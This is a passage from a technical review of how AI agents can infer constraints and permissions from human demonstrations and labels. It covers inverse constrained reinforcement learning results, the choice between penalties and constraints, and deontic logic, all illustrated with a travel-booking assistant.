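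The first of the proof's two parts shows that demonstrations cannot distinguish the two sets. A driver who never hits a tree must also stay out of the tube, because entering it makes a crash inevitable, and staying out of the tube rules out hitting a tree, because the tube includes the crash itself. Avoiding either set therefore leaves the same policies to choose from, and the same ones are best.

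The second part shows that the learner picks the larger set. Qadri and colleagues assume that both the learner and the expert receive a small bonus for varied behaviour, so each has some chance of visiting every state it is free to visit. At the start, the learner has no constraint and visits every state, including the trees. The expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The best way to tell their states apart is to score each state $s$ by

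$$\hat{c}(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where $\rho$ measures how often each of them visits it. Inside the tube the denominator is zero and the score is infinite, while everywhere else it is finite. One round of exact learning therefore forbids precisely the tube.

Real experts do not visit every safe state, so the learner may forbid safe states too. Demonstrations from many tasks reduce this problem. The proof also assumes that a crash is certain from inside the tube. The formal definition is broader and includes any state from which the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind, would cause a crash.

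Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, using demonstrations for about 200 start and goal pairs. They trained one learner on an agile car and another on a car with less than half the steering and speed control. Each learned constraint resembled the tube that a standard solver calculated for that car. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle, because the car could turn away at the last moment. They suggest that this is why earlier researchers, who often used agile systems, believed they were recovering the failures themselves.

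The tube depends on the car as well as the trees, so a constraint learned from one car may not suit another. If the demonstrators' brakes were half as strong, they would need 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and the learned constraint would rule out being any closer to the trees at that speed. A car with the stronger brakes would then have to keep twice the distance it needs. The travel assistant could learn a similarly outdated rule from humans who book by telephone. They never leave a trip unbooked when the office closes, but software that can book at midnight doesn't need that deadline.

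Transferring a constraint from a car with strong brakes to one with weak brakes is less of a problem, provided the agent plans ahead. The car with weak brakes has to start braking 50 metres away, and if it does, it never enters the smaller region that drivers of the other car avoided. An agent that checked only its current state could still crash, because at 30 metres and 20 metres per second it would find no violation, but the weak brakes could no longer stop it in time. Qadri and colleagues expect a constraint from a moderately agile car to be too strict for a clumsier one, but this does not seem to follow from their assumption that the clumsier car's tube contains the other car's tube. Under that assumption, a policy that keeps the clumsier car out of its own tube keeps it out of both.

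They suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. The forbidden set would be close to the true set of failure states if at least one system were very agile. A direct label is simpler where an overseer can give one, because a person can look at a car 20 metres from a tree and say that it has not crashed yet.

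### Imagining the forbidden alternatives

Methods that repeatedly train an agent on an estimated constraint let the agent break the real one during training, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Offline methods learn from a fixed set of records, but the main earlier one, ICSDICE, needs records of behaviour that may have been unsafe. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method called Counterfactual KKT, which uses only safe demonstrations and generates the unsafe examples in a model.

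KKT stands for Karush-Kuhn-Tucker, after three mathematicians who worked out the conditions that a best choice under constraints must satisfy. One condition is that if a small change would still increase the reward, some constraint must be blocking it. Suppose that comfort rises steadily with the fare, and a human assistant always spends exactly 700 euros. A constraint must be stopping the assistant from spending 701, so the limit is 700. A single demonstration can reveal a limit that took ten labels to find by repeated halving, but only if the demonstrator reaches that limit.

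When the form of a constraint is known except for one number, Zhang and colleagues solve for that number using one demonstrated trajectory and a learned model of the dynamics. In four simulated tasks, their estimates (true values in parentheses) were 0.048 (0.04), 64 (64), −2.98 (−3), and −2.05 (−3). They link the large error in the last task to demonstrations that fitted the optimality conditions less well.

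When the form is unknown, a neural network represents the constraint, and the method works as follows:

1. Learn from the demonstrations how actions change the state.
2. Take a stretch of 24 demonstrated steps, alter the actions at random, and use the learned model to predict what would have happened.
3. Estimate the reward over the altered stretch, plus the reward still to come from the state in which it ends.
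4. Keep the altered stretches that beat the demonstrator's own actions, and train the network to treat them as violations.
5. Train the network at the same time to accept the demonstrations and to satisfy approximate KKT conditions on them.

Step 4 applies the original inference from missed rewards to behaviour that nobody has carried out. Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is valid if the demonstrator is optimal and the learned models are exact. If an altered stretch led to a higher total reward without breaking a constraint, the demonstrator could have done better by following it, and so would not have been optimal. In five simulated robot tasks with imperfect models, between 92% and 100% of the stretches that the method kept contained a real violation.

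The table compares the resulting agents with those trained using ICSDICE. It gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, in which the agent broke the constraint.

| Robot and constraint | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged robot, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopping robot, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Running robot, limit on moving backwards | 83.0 | 54.3 |
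| Two-legged walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Counterfactual KKT learned its constraints from 50,000 demonstrated steps, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe behaviour. For both methods, the final agents trained on the larger set after the learned constraint had filtered it, so Counterfactual KKT's full procedure also used possibly unsafe data. Counterfactual KKT earned more reward on two of the five tasks and less on the other three. Results varied a lot between the ten runs of each experiment, and the improvement for the running robot could be due to chance. The walker still broke its speed limit in 7% of steps, which is far from satisfying a hard constraint.

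In four simulated mazes, the unsafe regions that the method inferred matched the real ones more closely than those inferred by ICSDICE. The overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two regions cover, averaged 0.71 for the method and 0.43 for ICSDICE.

Both sources of information were necessary. A network trained only on the imagined violations ranked safe and unsafe states well but rejected every step in the test data, because its training did not determine the threshold between them. A network trained only on the demonstrations and the KKT conditions was too permissive in four of the five robot tasks.

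Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the known reward with a learned one. When they trained the reward model only to predict reward values, the running robot broke its constraint in 134 of 1,000 steps. The number fell to 51 when they also trained the model to match how the true reward changes with small changes in state and action. But that extra training requires knowing the true reward function, so the test shows how accurate a learned reward would have to be without showing how to obtain one.

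## Should a prohibition be learned as a penalty or as a constraint?

An agent that knows the reward can copy a demonstrator's restraint in two ways. It can learn a constraint and refuse to break it, or it can learn a penalty, subtract it from the reward and maximise the result. Either would stop the travel assistant from booking first class on another person's card (D), but a modest penalty would not stop it from booking the last seat that saves the sale (D\*).

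### Absorbing the multiplier into the cost

Algorithms for constrained decision processes often use penalties too, but they adjust the size of the penalty during training. The agent maximises $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost. The number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the agent is over its budget and falls while it has room to spare. If the cost also has to be learned, the algorithm has three things to optimise. The game that Kim and colleagues describe becomes

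$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[J(\pi^E,\, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c)\big]$$

where $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi^E$ is the demonstrator's policy.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the multiplier $\lambda$ is unnecessary if the class of possible cost functions is closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying any function in the class by a non-negative number gives another function in the class. A cost of 1 with a multiplier of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 3 with a multiplier of 1, so the learner can fix $\lambda$ at 1 and reach every product $\lambda c$ by searching over $c$ alone. The problem is then ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, except that the learner already knows $r$ and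 has to infer only $-c$.

A network that outputs numbers between 0 and 1, like the one Anwar and colleagues used, does not meet the condition because it cannot output a cost of 3. Hugessen and colleagues removed the upper limit and added a term to the training objective that pulls the cost of demonstrated steps towards zero.

They tested this on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of their track, and compared it with an implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method that keeps the multiplier. They measured how many episodes contained a violation and how much reward the robot earned before its first violation. Across the five tasks, a basic version without the multiplier had fewer violations and generally earned more reward, though the difference in reward was not always statistically significant. A version with several refinements earned significantly more reward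 on all four summary statistics. Results for individual robots were less clear, and for two of the five the confidence intervals overlapped on both measures.

Hugessen and colleagues also tried demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the constraint. Both methods kept violations near zero, and the refined version earned significantly more reward only in the 20% case.

The two methods also trained their policies with different algorithms, so these results do not show that dropping the multiplier caused the improvement. Hugessen and colleagues conclude only that the simpler approach can be competitive. They also tested each learned cost in the environment where the agent had learned it, so they did not test how well it works when the task changes.

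### How many samples each approach needs

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reply that the simpler approach, which they call inverse reward correction, learns faster but transfers less safely. The learner seeks a correction $\Delta r(s,a)$ that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal for the reward $r + \Delta r$, with no constraint. In the travel example, the correction could be −3 for an unauthorised charge and 0 otherwise, which lowers D from 12 to 9 and makes A the best option at 10.

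They consider a learner that samples every state-action pair equally often, and each time sees where the action leads and what the demonstrator would do in that state. Leaving out logarithmic factors, these numbers of samples are enough:

| What the learner infers | Sufficient number of samples |
|---|---|
| Reward correction | $\dfrac{4\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2}$ |
| Constraint | $\dfrac{\gamma^2 \sigma^2\, SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\epsilon^2}$ |

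Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\epsilon$ is the allowed error. The bound for constraints, from *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The constants also differ, and $\sigma$ becomes large if some action is only slightly better or worse than the demonstrator's.

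The extra factor arises because a constraint learner must forbid the unused actions that would have earned more than the demonstrator's, so it has to estimate which actions those are. A correction only has to make the demonstrator's actions the best ones.

Both figures are upper bounds, so they do not prove that learning a constraint needs 100 times as many samples. A better proof or sampling method might narrow the gap. Proving that the gap is real would take a lower bound on the samples any constraint learner needs. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves a lower bound for a different problem, in which the agent already knows what the constraint limits and has to find a good policy that satisfies it.

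### A penalty that stops working

Yue and colleagues illustrate the problem of transfer with two paths to a goal, one of which passes through an unsafe state. The demonstrator takes the safe path although it earns less. The agent learns a penalty for the unsafe state and then moves to a target environment with slightly different rewards and dynamics. The penalty and the new rewards depend on a number $\beta$, which is 0.5 in this table:

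| Situation | Unsafe path | Safe path | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, no penalty | 2 | 1 | unsafe path |
| Source, penalty of 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | safe path |
| Target, same penalty | 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 | 0.5 | unsafe path |
| Target, hard constraint | forbidden | 0.5 | safe path |

The demonstrations show only that the penalty must be greater than 1. The target environment requires a penalty greater than 2, so a penalty of 3 would have worked in both environments and explained the demonstrations equally well. The agent fails because it learned a penalty only a little larger than the source environment required.

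A designer who knows the largest possible reward can choose a penalty that always outweighs it. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the total discounted reward is at most 10. A penalty above 10 then deters the agent from entering the unsafe state on purpose, as long as the agent can be sure of avoiding that state. If it might enter the state by accident, a penalty this large could make it take long detours to remove a tiny risk. In that case, a hard constraint may leave no allowed policy.

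### Four grids and a running robot

Yue and colleagues tested both approaches in four grids of 7 × 7 cells. The agent had to reach a goal without entering forbidden cells, and each entry incurred a cost of 1. In the source versions, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and moved at random 5% of the time. In the target versions, the reward was 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the grid, and the agent moved at random 10% of the time.

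In the source grids, agents with a reward correction reached the expert's performance sooner. In the target grids, policies trained with the old corrections entered forbidden cells. With the learned constraints, violations fell to zero and reward rose to the expert's level. Each result is an average of three runs.

Such large changes in reward make it hard for a fixed penalty to work. All the reward in these grids comes from the goal, so multiplying the penalty by the same factor as the goal's reward would have kept the paths in the same order, apart from the effect of the extra noise. The experiment shows that an unadjusted penalty is unsafe, but it does not compare constraints with a penalty that grows with the reward.

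In a test with a simulated two-legged runner that had to stay out of one region, the researchers made a smaller change, raising all rewards by 10% and adding noise to the runner's observations. The correction again worked sooner in the source and failed to keep the runner safe in the target, while the learned constraint transferred better. Because the rewards and the noise changed together, the test does not show how much of the failure came from the higher rewards.

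Anwar and colleagues had already found that learned constraints can still work on a different robot. They transferred a constraint from a four-legged robot to one with two disabled legs, and to a simple point robot with a different reward. Both then performed as well as an expert.

### Learning a penalty but using it as a constraint

Yue and colleagues' results seem to contradict Hugessen and colleagues' claim that their method involves "no loss in the transferability of the constraint", but the two groups describe different procedures. Yue and colleagues add the old correction to the new reward, while Hugessen and colleagues propose to use the learned cost as a constraint in the new task and find a new multiplier there. In the two-path example, the unsafe state would then keep its cost of 1.5. A budget of zero forbids any positive cost, so the agent would take the safe path whatever the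 rewards.

An agent can therefore learn a prohibition as a penalty and still enforce it as a constraint, but only if the learned cost applies to the prohibited behaviour. A correction of +1.5 for the safe path would explain the source demonstrations just as well as −1.5 for the unsafe state, but it would not identify any state to forbid. Yue and colleagues' definition allows such corrections. Hugessen and colleagues largely avoid them by favouring positive costs and keeping the cost of demonstrated steps close to zero. Neither paper tests this procedure in a new task, so only argument supports it so far.

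### What the constraint does not protect against

Yue and colleagues' safety guarantee for hard constraints covers only actions that are forbidden and tempting in both environments, where "tempting" means earning more reward than the demonstrator's choice. Suppose the flights in the human assistant's records always had free seats. The assistant had nothing to gain by cancelling a stranger's reservation, so the records give the learner no reason to forbid it. When a flight is full, cancelling becomes tempting, and neither a learned constraint nor a learned penalty would prevent it.

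A transferred constraint may also forbid too much. Yue and colleagues prove that the agent will earn close to the best possible reward if the true constraint stays the same, the dynamics change little and the learned cost already performs well with the new reward. The condition on dynamics is restrictive because the learned constraint depends on the dynamics of the system that produced the demonstrations, as Qadri and colleagues showed.

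The protection is weaker for soft constraints. With discounting, the agent can always enter a costly state late enough for the cost to fit within the budget, so no state is completely off limits. Yue and colleagues still found an advantage for the learned cost when only the rewards changed. In one of the grids, with a small budget for violations, they raised the goal's reward in steps from 1 to 2. The learned cost kept the agent within the budget at every level, while the correction did so up to a reward of 1.4 and failed from 1.6 upwards.

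A learned cost can also fail when the dynamics change. Suppose that entering a state has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8, ignoring a discount that applies equally to all these figures. A learned cost of 0.85 is slightly too low, but it still rules out a path that is certain to enter the state. In a new environment, the same path enters the state only 90% of the time. Its true expected cost is 0.9, still over the budget, but the agent calculates 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 and takes the path.

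### Limits that no fixed penalty reproduces

With a soft constraint, there may be no fixed penalty that produces the right behaviour, even in the original task. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an example with two actions. The first earns 0 and the second earns 2, but the agent may take the second at most 75% of the time. An agent that only maximises reward always takes the second action if the penalty on it is below 2, and never takes it if the penalty is above 2. At exactly 2 the agent is indifferent, so taking the action 75% of the time is optimal, but so is taking it every time.

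Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the difficulty disappears if the agent also receives a suitable bonus for varied behaviour, because some penalty then gives exactly the constrained solution. With a standard bonus based on entropy, an agent whose two actions differ in reward by $g$ takes the better one with probability $e^g/(1+e^g)$. A penalty of about 0.9 on the better action reduces $g$ from 2 to 1.1 and the probability from 88% to 75%. But the penalty needed depends on the reward. If the better action's advantage were 3 before the penalty, the agent would still take it 89% of the time, and the penalty would have to rise to 1.9 to bring this down to 75%.

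*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues more broadly against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. Finding a suitable penalty can take many attempts. In one test, where a neural network could keep at most half of its connections, finding the right penalty took seven full training runs, whereas a method that adjusts the multiplier during training can meet the limit in one.

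Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a constraint makes it easier to hold developers to account. An auditor can check the requirement "No more than 1% of answers may be unsafe", and anyone can see when a developer relaxes it to 2%. Lowering a penalty from 5 to 4 may have the same effect but look like routine tuning. This argument applies only where somebody has set a firm limit. They accept that penalties may be more appropriate for soft preferences, or for one objective among several.

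### If the constraint is known and the reward is not

Hugessen, Yue and their colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraint and infers the reward. In their example with two actions, the learner sees a demonstrator take the second action 75% of the time. If it ignores the constraint, it concludes that the second action is worth 1.1 more than the first. If it takes the constraint into account, it can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, because the constraint may be stopping the demonstrator from taking the second action more often. This answer is less precise, but it includes the true difference of 2.

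The mistake matters when the limit no longer applies. The demonstrator would then take the second action 88% of the time, but an agent trained on a difference of 1.1 would still take it 75% of the time. Similarly, a travel assistant that had learned a penalty for first class, when the real obstacle was a missing authorisation, would still avoid first class after the cardholder consented.

With the entropy bonus, the rewards that explain a demonstrator's policy $\pi^E$ all have the form

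$$r(s,a) = \log \pi^E(a \mid s) + \eta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(s')] + \sum_i \xi_i\, c_i(s,a), \qquad \xi_i \ge 0$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The terms with $\eta$, which can be any function of the state, are called potential shaping. They change the rewards without changing which policy is best. The sum covers every constraint whose budget the demonstrator uses up completely. Without constraints, only the shaping terms are unknown. Each constraint that holds the demonstrator back adds another unknown, $\xi_i$, because the learner cannot tell how much more the demonstrator would have done without it.

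Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to work for all small changes in the dynamics and all constraint limits only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. If every reward function is possible, demonstrations from a single environment with more than one state can never determine the reward this precisely. They can if the designer rules out enough reward functions in advance that no two of those remaining differ only by a combination of shaping terms and constraint costs.

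They tested this in a grid of 36 cells with two rewarding cells and limits on how often the agent could enter two forbidden areas. The learners were given the demonstrator's exact policy. Some could assign rewards only to the 20 cells at the edge, where the true rewards were. This restriction was enough to identify the reward. The table shows how far each resulting agent fell short of the best policy, on a scale where the true reward is at most 0.5 per step.

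| Learner | Same limits as in training | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints, rewards only at the edge | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Knows the constraints, rewards anywhere | below 0.0001 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the constraints, rewards only at the edge | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the constraints, rewards anywhere | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The learner that ignored the constraints but could place rewards anywhere came close to the best policy while the constraints applied, because it could imitate their effect by placing low rewards in and around the forbidden areas. Once the constraints were removed, those low rewards made it the worst of the four learners.

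Demonstrations from several environments can also narrow down the reward if the dynamics differ enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer demonstrations to do this. It first collects some from every available environment, then collects more where they would most reduce uncertainty about the reward.

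## What do formal theories of permission and obligation say a label means?

An assistant that has labels on particular options may still need to answer more general questions, such as whether it may fly or whether it has to book anything at all. Deontic logic, the branch of logic about what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, offers several ways to derive general answers from the labels, and the results sometimes differ.

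### Obligations that follow from five labels

The usual starting point is standard deontic logic, which divides possible worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Hansson (2002), in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, points out that these worlds can simply be the combinations of actions open to somebody. For the travel assistant, they can be the five options, of which the overseer accepts A, B and C. Following the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), doing something is

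- obligatory if it happens in every acceptable option
- permitted if it happens in at least one acceptable option
- forbidden if it happens in no acceptable option
- optional if it happens in some acceptable options but not in others.

The assistant books something in every acceptable option (A, B and C), so booking something is obligatory. It charges another person's card only in D, which is unacceptable, so charging another person's card is forbidden. Flying is optional, because A is a flight and C is not. The logic also makes first-class travel forbidden, because D is the only first-class option. The logic does not distinguish the feature that made an option unacceptable from other features of that option.

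These conclusions depend on the five options being exhaustive. If the assistant could also hand the task back to the colleague, and the overseer would accept that, booking something would no longer be obligatory. If the airline offered a free upgrade and the overseer accepted it, first class would no longer be forbidden. A new option can cancel an obligation or a prohibition, but it cannot cancel a permission, provided that the old labels stay the same when options are added. One "acceptable" label on a flight is therefore enough to show that flying is permitted in this sense. To conclude that an action is forbidden, a learner needs an "unacceptable" label on every option that involves it, and to conclude that an action is obligatory, it needs one on every option that leaves it out. The label on D is enough to show that using another person's card is forbidden, and the label on E is enough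 to show that booking something is obligatory, but only if the learner knows that there are no other options.

Standard deontic logic also assumes that at least one option is acceptable, but a real overseer may well reject them all. If the overseer rejected all five, "book something" and "book nothing" would both be obligatory, because both would trivially hold in every acceptable option when there were none.

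### Some flights or all flights

Anyone who says that an action is permitted may mean one of two things. Anglberger, Gratzl and Roy (2015), in *Obligation, Free Choice, and the Logic of Weakest Permissions*, use the example of permission to board a plane. It could mean that every way of boarding complies with the regulations, or only that at least one way does. Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, gives the standard formulas for both:

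$$P_{\text{some}}\,p = \Diamond(p \wedge d), \qquad P_{\text{every}}\,p = \Box(p \to d)$$

Here $d$ means that the agent meets every demand on it, $\Diamond$ means "in at least one option" and $\Box$ means "in every option". The table applies these formulas to the travel options, with $d$ true in A, B and C.

| What the assistant does | Options | Some way allowed? | Every way allowed? | Obligatory in standard deontic logic? |
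|---|---|---|---|---|
| books something | A, B, C, D | yes | no | yes |
| flies | A, B, D | yes | no | no |
| takes the train | C | yes | yes | no |
| charges another person's card | D | no | no | no, forbidden |
| books something without charging another person's card | A, B, C | yes | yes | yes |

Flying is permitted in the sense that some flights are allowed, but not in the sense that all are, because flight D is not allowed.

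Suppose the overseer labels descriptions instead of options, and marks "flying" as acceptable. Each of the three flights is either acceptable or unacceptable, so there are eight possible combinations. If the overseer means that every flight is allowed, only one combination remains, and the assistant may book D. If the overseer means that some flight is allowed, seven remain, and the assistant doesn't know which flight it may book. Marking "flying" as unacceptable would settle all three flights if the overseer means that no flight is allowed, but would rule out only one combination if the overseer means that not every flight is allowed.

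A label on a single act avoids this ambiguity, because there is only one way to do it. In practice, however, most options are descriptions that fit many acts. "A direct flight within budget" leaves open the airline, the seat and the method of payment, and the overseer might object to some of the possible choices. A trajectory the agent has already carried out is much more specific, so a label on it is less ambiguous than a label on a proposed action.

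Uncertain outcomes create a further ambiguity when an overseer specifies permitted actions by their result. Shi imagines a factory that may discharge any amount of a pollutant into a river as long as the fish survive. The fish die if the total exceeds 100 grams a day, and another factory discharges up to 60. If the regulation permits every amount that ensures the fish's survival, the factory may discharge up to 40 grams. If it permits every amount that leaves survival possible, the limit is 100. Shi distinguishes two more kinds of permission. One holds when at least one permitted action ensures the result, and the other when at least one leaves it possible. Shi proves that none of the four can be defined in terms of the others. If there is only one agent and every action has a certain outcome, the four reduce to two.

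### Permission by silence and permission by decree

Logicians often call the "every way" sense strong permission, but they also use the term for an action that a norm expressly allows. Anglberger and colleagues trace this second sense to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, whose work in 1951 launched modern deontic logic. An action is weakly permitted if nothing forbids it. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) points out that something can be neither obligatory nor expressly permitted, so strong permission in this second sense does not follow from the absence of an obligation.

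An "acceptable" label on A makes A strongly permitted in von Wright's sense. If the overseer has never labelled B, and no known rule excludes it, B is only weakly permitted. Standard deontic logic cannot represent this difference, because it classes everything as obligatory, optional or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a gap in the law is websites that stored people's search data before any law dealt with the practice. According to *Varieties of permission and judicial discretion*, the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin held that making sense of such gaps requires a sharp distinction between strong and weak permission. Whether an agent should act on a weak permission depends on how the learner fills gaps in the labels.

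Bulygin and Carlos Alchourrón also distinguished norms from norm-propositions. As Åqvist (2008) explains, a norm prescribes, permits or prohibits something, while a norm-proposition reports that a norm exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with the sentence "You may park here for one hour". An official who says this may be granting permission, but a passer-by is only describing the local rules. On the usual view, only the passer-by can be mistaken.

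An acceptability label could report an existing standard or decide what is allowed. If it reports a standard, such as a company's travel policy, the label can be wrong, and it makes sense for a learner to estimate the overseer's error rate. If the overseer has the authority to decide, the label itself determines whether the option is allowed. That decision may be unwise, or differ from what the same overseer decides tomorrow, but there is no independent correct answer to check it against. The noisy threshold model described earlier fits the first case better. In the second, a learner that discounted an "unacceptable" label as probable noise would be overruling the overseer.

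### Permission to choose

If the overseer says "You may take the plane or the train", the assistant will normally understand that it may take either. Logicians call this free-choice permission and write the principle as

$$P(p \vee q) \to P p \wedge P q$$

The free-choice principle holds if "permitted" means that every way of doing something is allowed. If it means that some way is allowed, a different principle holds: anything permitted stays permitted when the description becomes broader, so $P p \to P(p \vee q)$. A logic that accepts both principles for the same kind of permission is useless, because permitting one thing then permits everything. From "You may take the train", the second principle gives "You may take the train or charge another person's card", and the first then gives "You may charge another person's card". Anglberger and colleagues keep the free-choice principle and give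 up the other.

Critics object that free choice alone permits too much. Flying is equivalent to either flying and charging another person's card or flying without charging another person's card, so if flying is permitted, the principle also permits flying and charging another person's card. Anglberger and colleagues reply that the original permission was badly described, and that the overseer actually permitted flying without charging another person's card. Alternatively, a learner could treat the permission as a default with unstated exceptions. Both replies are reasonable, but they put a heavy burden on an overseer who labels descriptions, because somebody has to state the exceptions or the learner has to guess them.

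*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) considers a similar case, in which somebody has permission to "work or relax or not pay the bill" but also has an obligation to pay the bill. Unrestricted free choice would permit them not to pay. The paper notes that this principle leads to an explosion of permissions, and uses a guarded version instead.

Anglberger and colleagues also use the "every way" sense to define obligation. In their logic, an action is obligatory only if it is permitted and doing anything else that is permitted involves doing it too. The obligation is therefore the weakest permission, the least specific description that covers only allowed acts. The travel assistant's obligation is "book A, B or C". "Book something" is too broad because it includes D, and "take the direct flight" is too narrow because the assistant may take the train instead.

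When every option has a label, this obligation contains exactly the same information as the labels, which is that the assistant must do one of the things the overseer accepts. It may be the most natural account of what a complete set of acceptability labels requires. It also avoids Ross's paradox, an oddity of standard deontic logic in which an obligation to post a letter implies an obligation to post it or burn it. "Post it or burn it" is too broad to be the weakest permission, because burning the letter is not allowed.

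*Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) objects that if a system has norms requiring several things, the logic can derive only a single obligation to do all of them together, and none of the separate obligations. The assistant could not derive "book something" and "do not charge another person's card" as two obligations. This matters when the assistant breaks one of them, because it may still be able to fulfil the other.

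### When only unacceptable options are left

Suppose A, B and C sell out, leaving only D and E. The overseer has labelled both unacceptable, and we can't tell from the labels which is less bad.

Logicians call a duty that applies only after another duty has been broken a contrary-to-duty obligation. The classic puzzle comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. In fact, he doesn't go. With $g$ for going and $t$ for telling, the most direct translation into standard deontic logic is

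$$O g, \qquad O(g \to t), \qquad \neg g \to O\neg t, \qquad \neg g$$

The first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, and the last two imply that he ought not to, so the translation is contradictory even though the story is consistent. Other translations avoid the contradiction but make one of the four statements follow from another, although the statements are independent in the story.

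One solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Bengt Hansson (not the Hansson quoted above), is to rank all possible worlds. An obligation to do $q$ given $p$ holds if $q$ is true in all the best worlds where $p$ is true. When only D and E are left, the learner has to find the better of the two. With the good-enough values used earlier, D is worth 2 and E is worth 0, so the assistant should charge the other person's card. An overseer who thinks that misusing a card is worse than any missed trip would want the assistant to book nothing. Both overseers give the same five labels, so the labels don't contain the information this solution requires, though a single comparison between D and E would supply it.

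Contrary-to-duty obligations are easy to confuse with exceptions. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a cottage that must not have a fence. If it has one anyway, the fence must be white, which is a contrary-to-duty obligation. A fence is allowed if the cottage is by the sea. This is an exception, so a seaside fence breaks no rule and can be any colour. Away from the sea, a white fence is still a violation, but a lesser one than a fence of another colour.

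Acceptability labels can express the exception, because the seaside fence gets a different label, but they cannot express the duty to paint the forbidden fence white, because the white fence and the brown one are both unacceptable. Similarly, an overseer may want an assistant to tell the colleague at once if it fails to book a trip. Failing and telling the colleague gets the same label as failing and keeping quiet, so the labels give a learner no basis for preferring the first.

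An agent also needs to know when a contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses an example in which a man who is going to kill his mother ought to do it gently. If the duty took effect merely because he will kill her, his own bad intention would oblige him to murder her gently. Some logicians therefore let the duty take effect only when the condition is settled and nobody can change it. On this view, the assistant may choose between D and E if the acceptable tickets have sold out, but not if it has merely decided not to buy one.

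### Deriving permissions from a ranking

Bengt Hansson's solution ranks whole worlds. Sven Ove Hansson, the author of *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, bases permission on a ranking of actions. The exact condition on prohibition is

$$F p \;\wedge\; p \ge q \;\to\; F q$$

where $F p$ means that $p$ is forbidden and $p \ge q$ means that $p$ is at least as good as $q$. In words, anything that is no better than a forbidden action is also forbidden. Hansson shows that this is equivalent to a condition on permission: anything at least as good as a permitted action is also permitted.

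If the ranking is complete and the number of actions is finite, this condition is the good-enough standard without the numbers. The permitted actions are those above some point in the ranking, but the condition does not fix that point. A learner can use the condition to combine acceptability labels with preference labels. If the overseer accepts the slow train and prefers the direct flight, the learner can conclude that the flight is permitted without asking.

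The condition can also reveal that the learner is using the wrong ranking. If the overseer accepts the train and rejects D\*, but ranks D\* above the train because it saves the sale, that ranking doesn't determine permission. Neither does ranking the chatbot answers described earlier by helpfulness, since the more helpful answer was the unsafe one. An overseer who rejects D\* could still satisfy Hansson's condition with a moral ranking that puts every misuse of a card below every honest option.

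Hansson's condition does not apply directly to obligations. Suppose you ought to return a borrowed car on time. Returning it washed and with a full tank would be better still, but that does not make it obligatory. For obligations, Hansson compares how bad it would be to fail to do each thing. If you ought to do $p$, and failing to do $q$ would be at least as bad as failing to do $p$, then you also ought to do $q$.

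Hansson rejects the principle of standard deontic logic that whatever follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory, and this approach is meant to avoid it. Suppose you must take a boat without its owner's consent and use it to rescue someone who is drowning. The principle implies that you are obligated to take the boat without consent. A learner could make a similar mistake with labels. If the flight with a stop were the only acceptable option, standard deontic logic would make waiting at an airport obligatory, but the learner would be wrong to conclude that the overseer wants the colleague to wait.

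To rank a general description such as "flying", Hansson considers the best and the worst ways of carrying it out. One of his formulas is a weighted average of the two:

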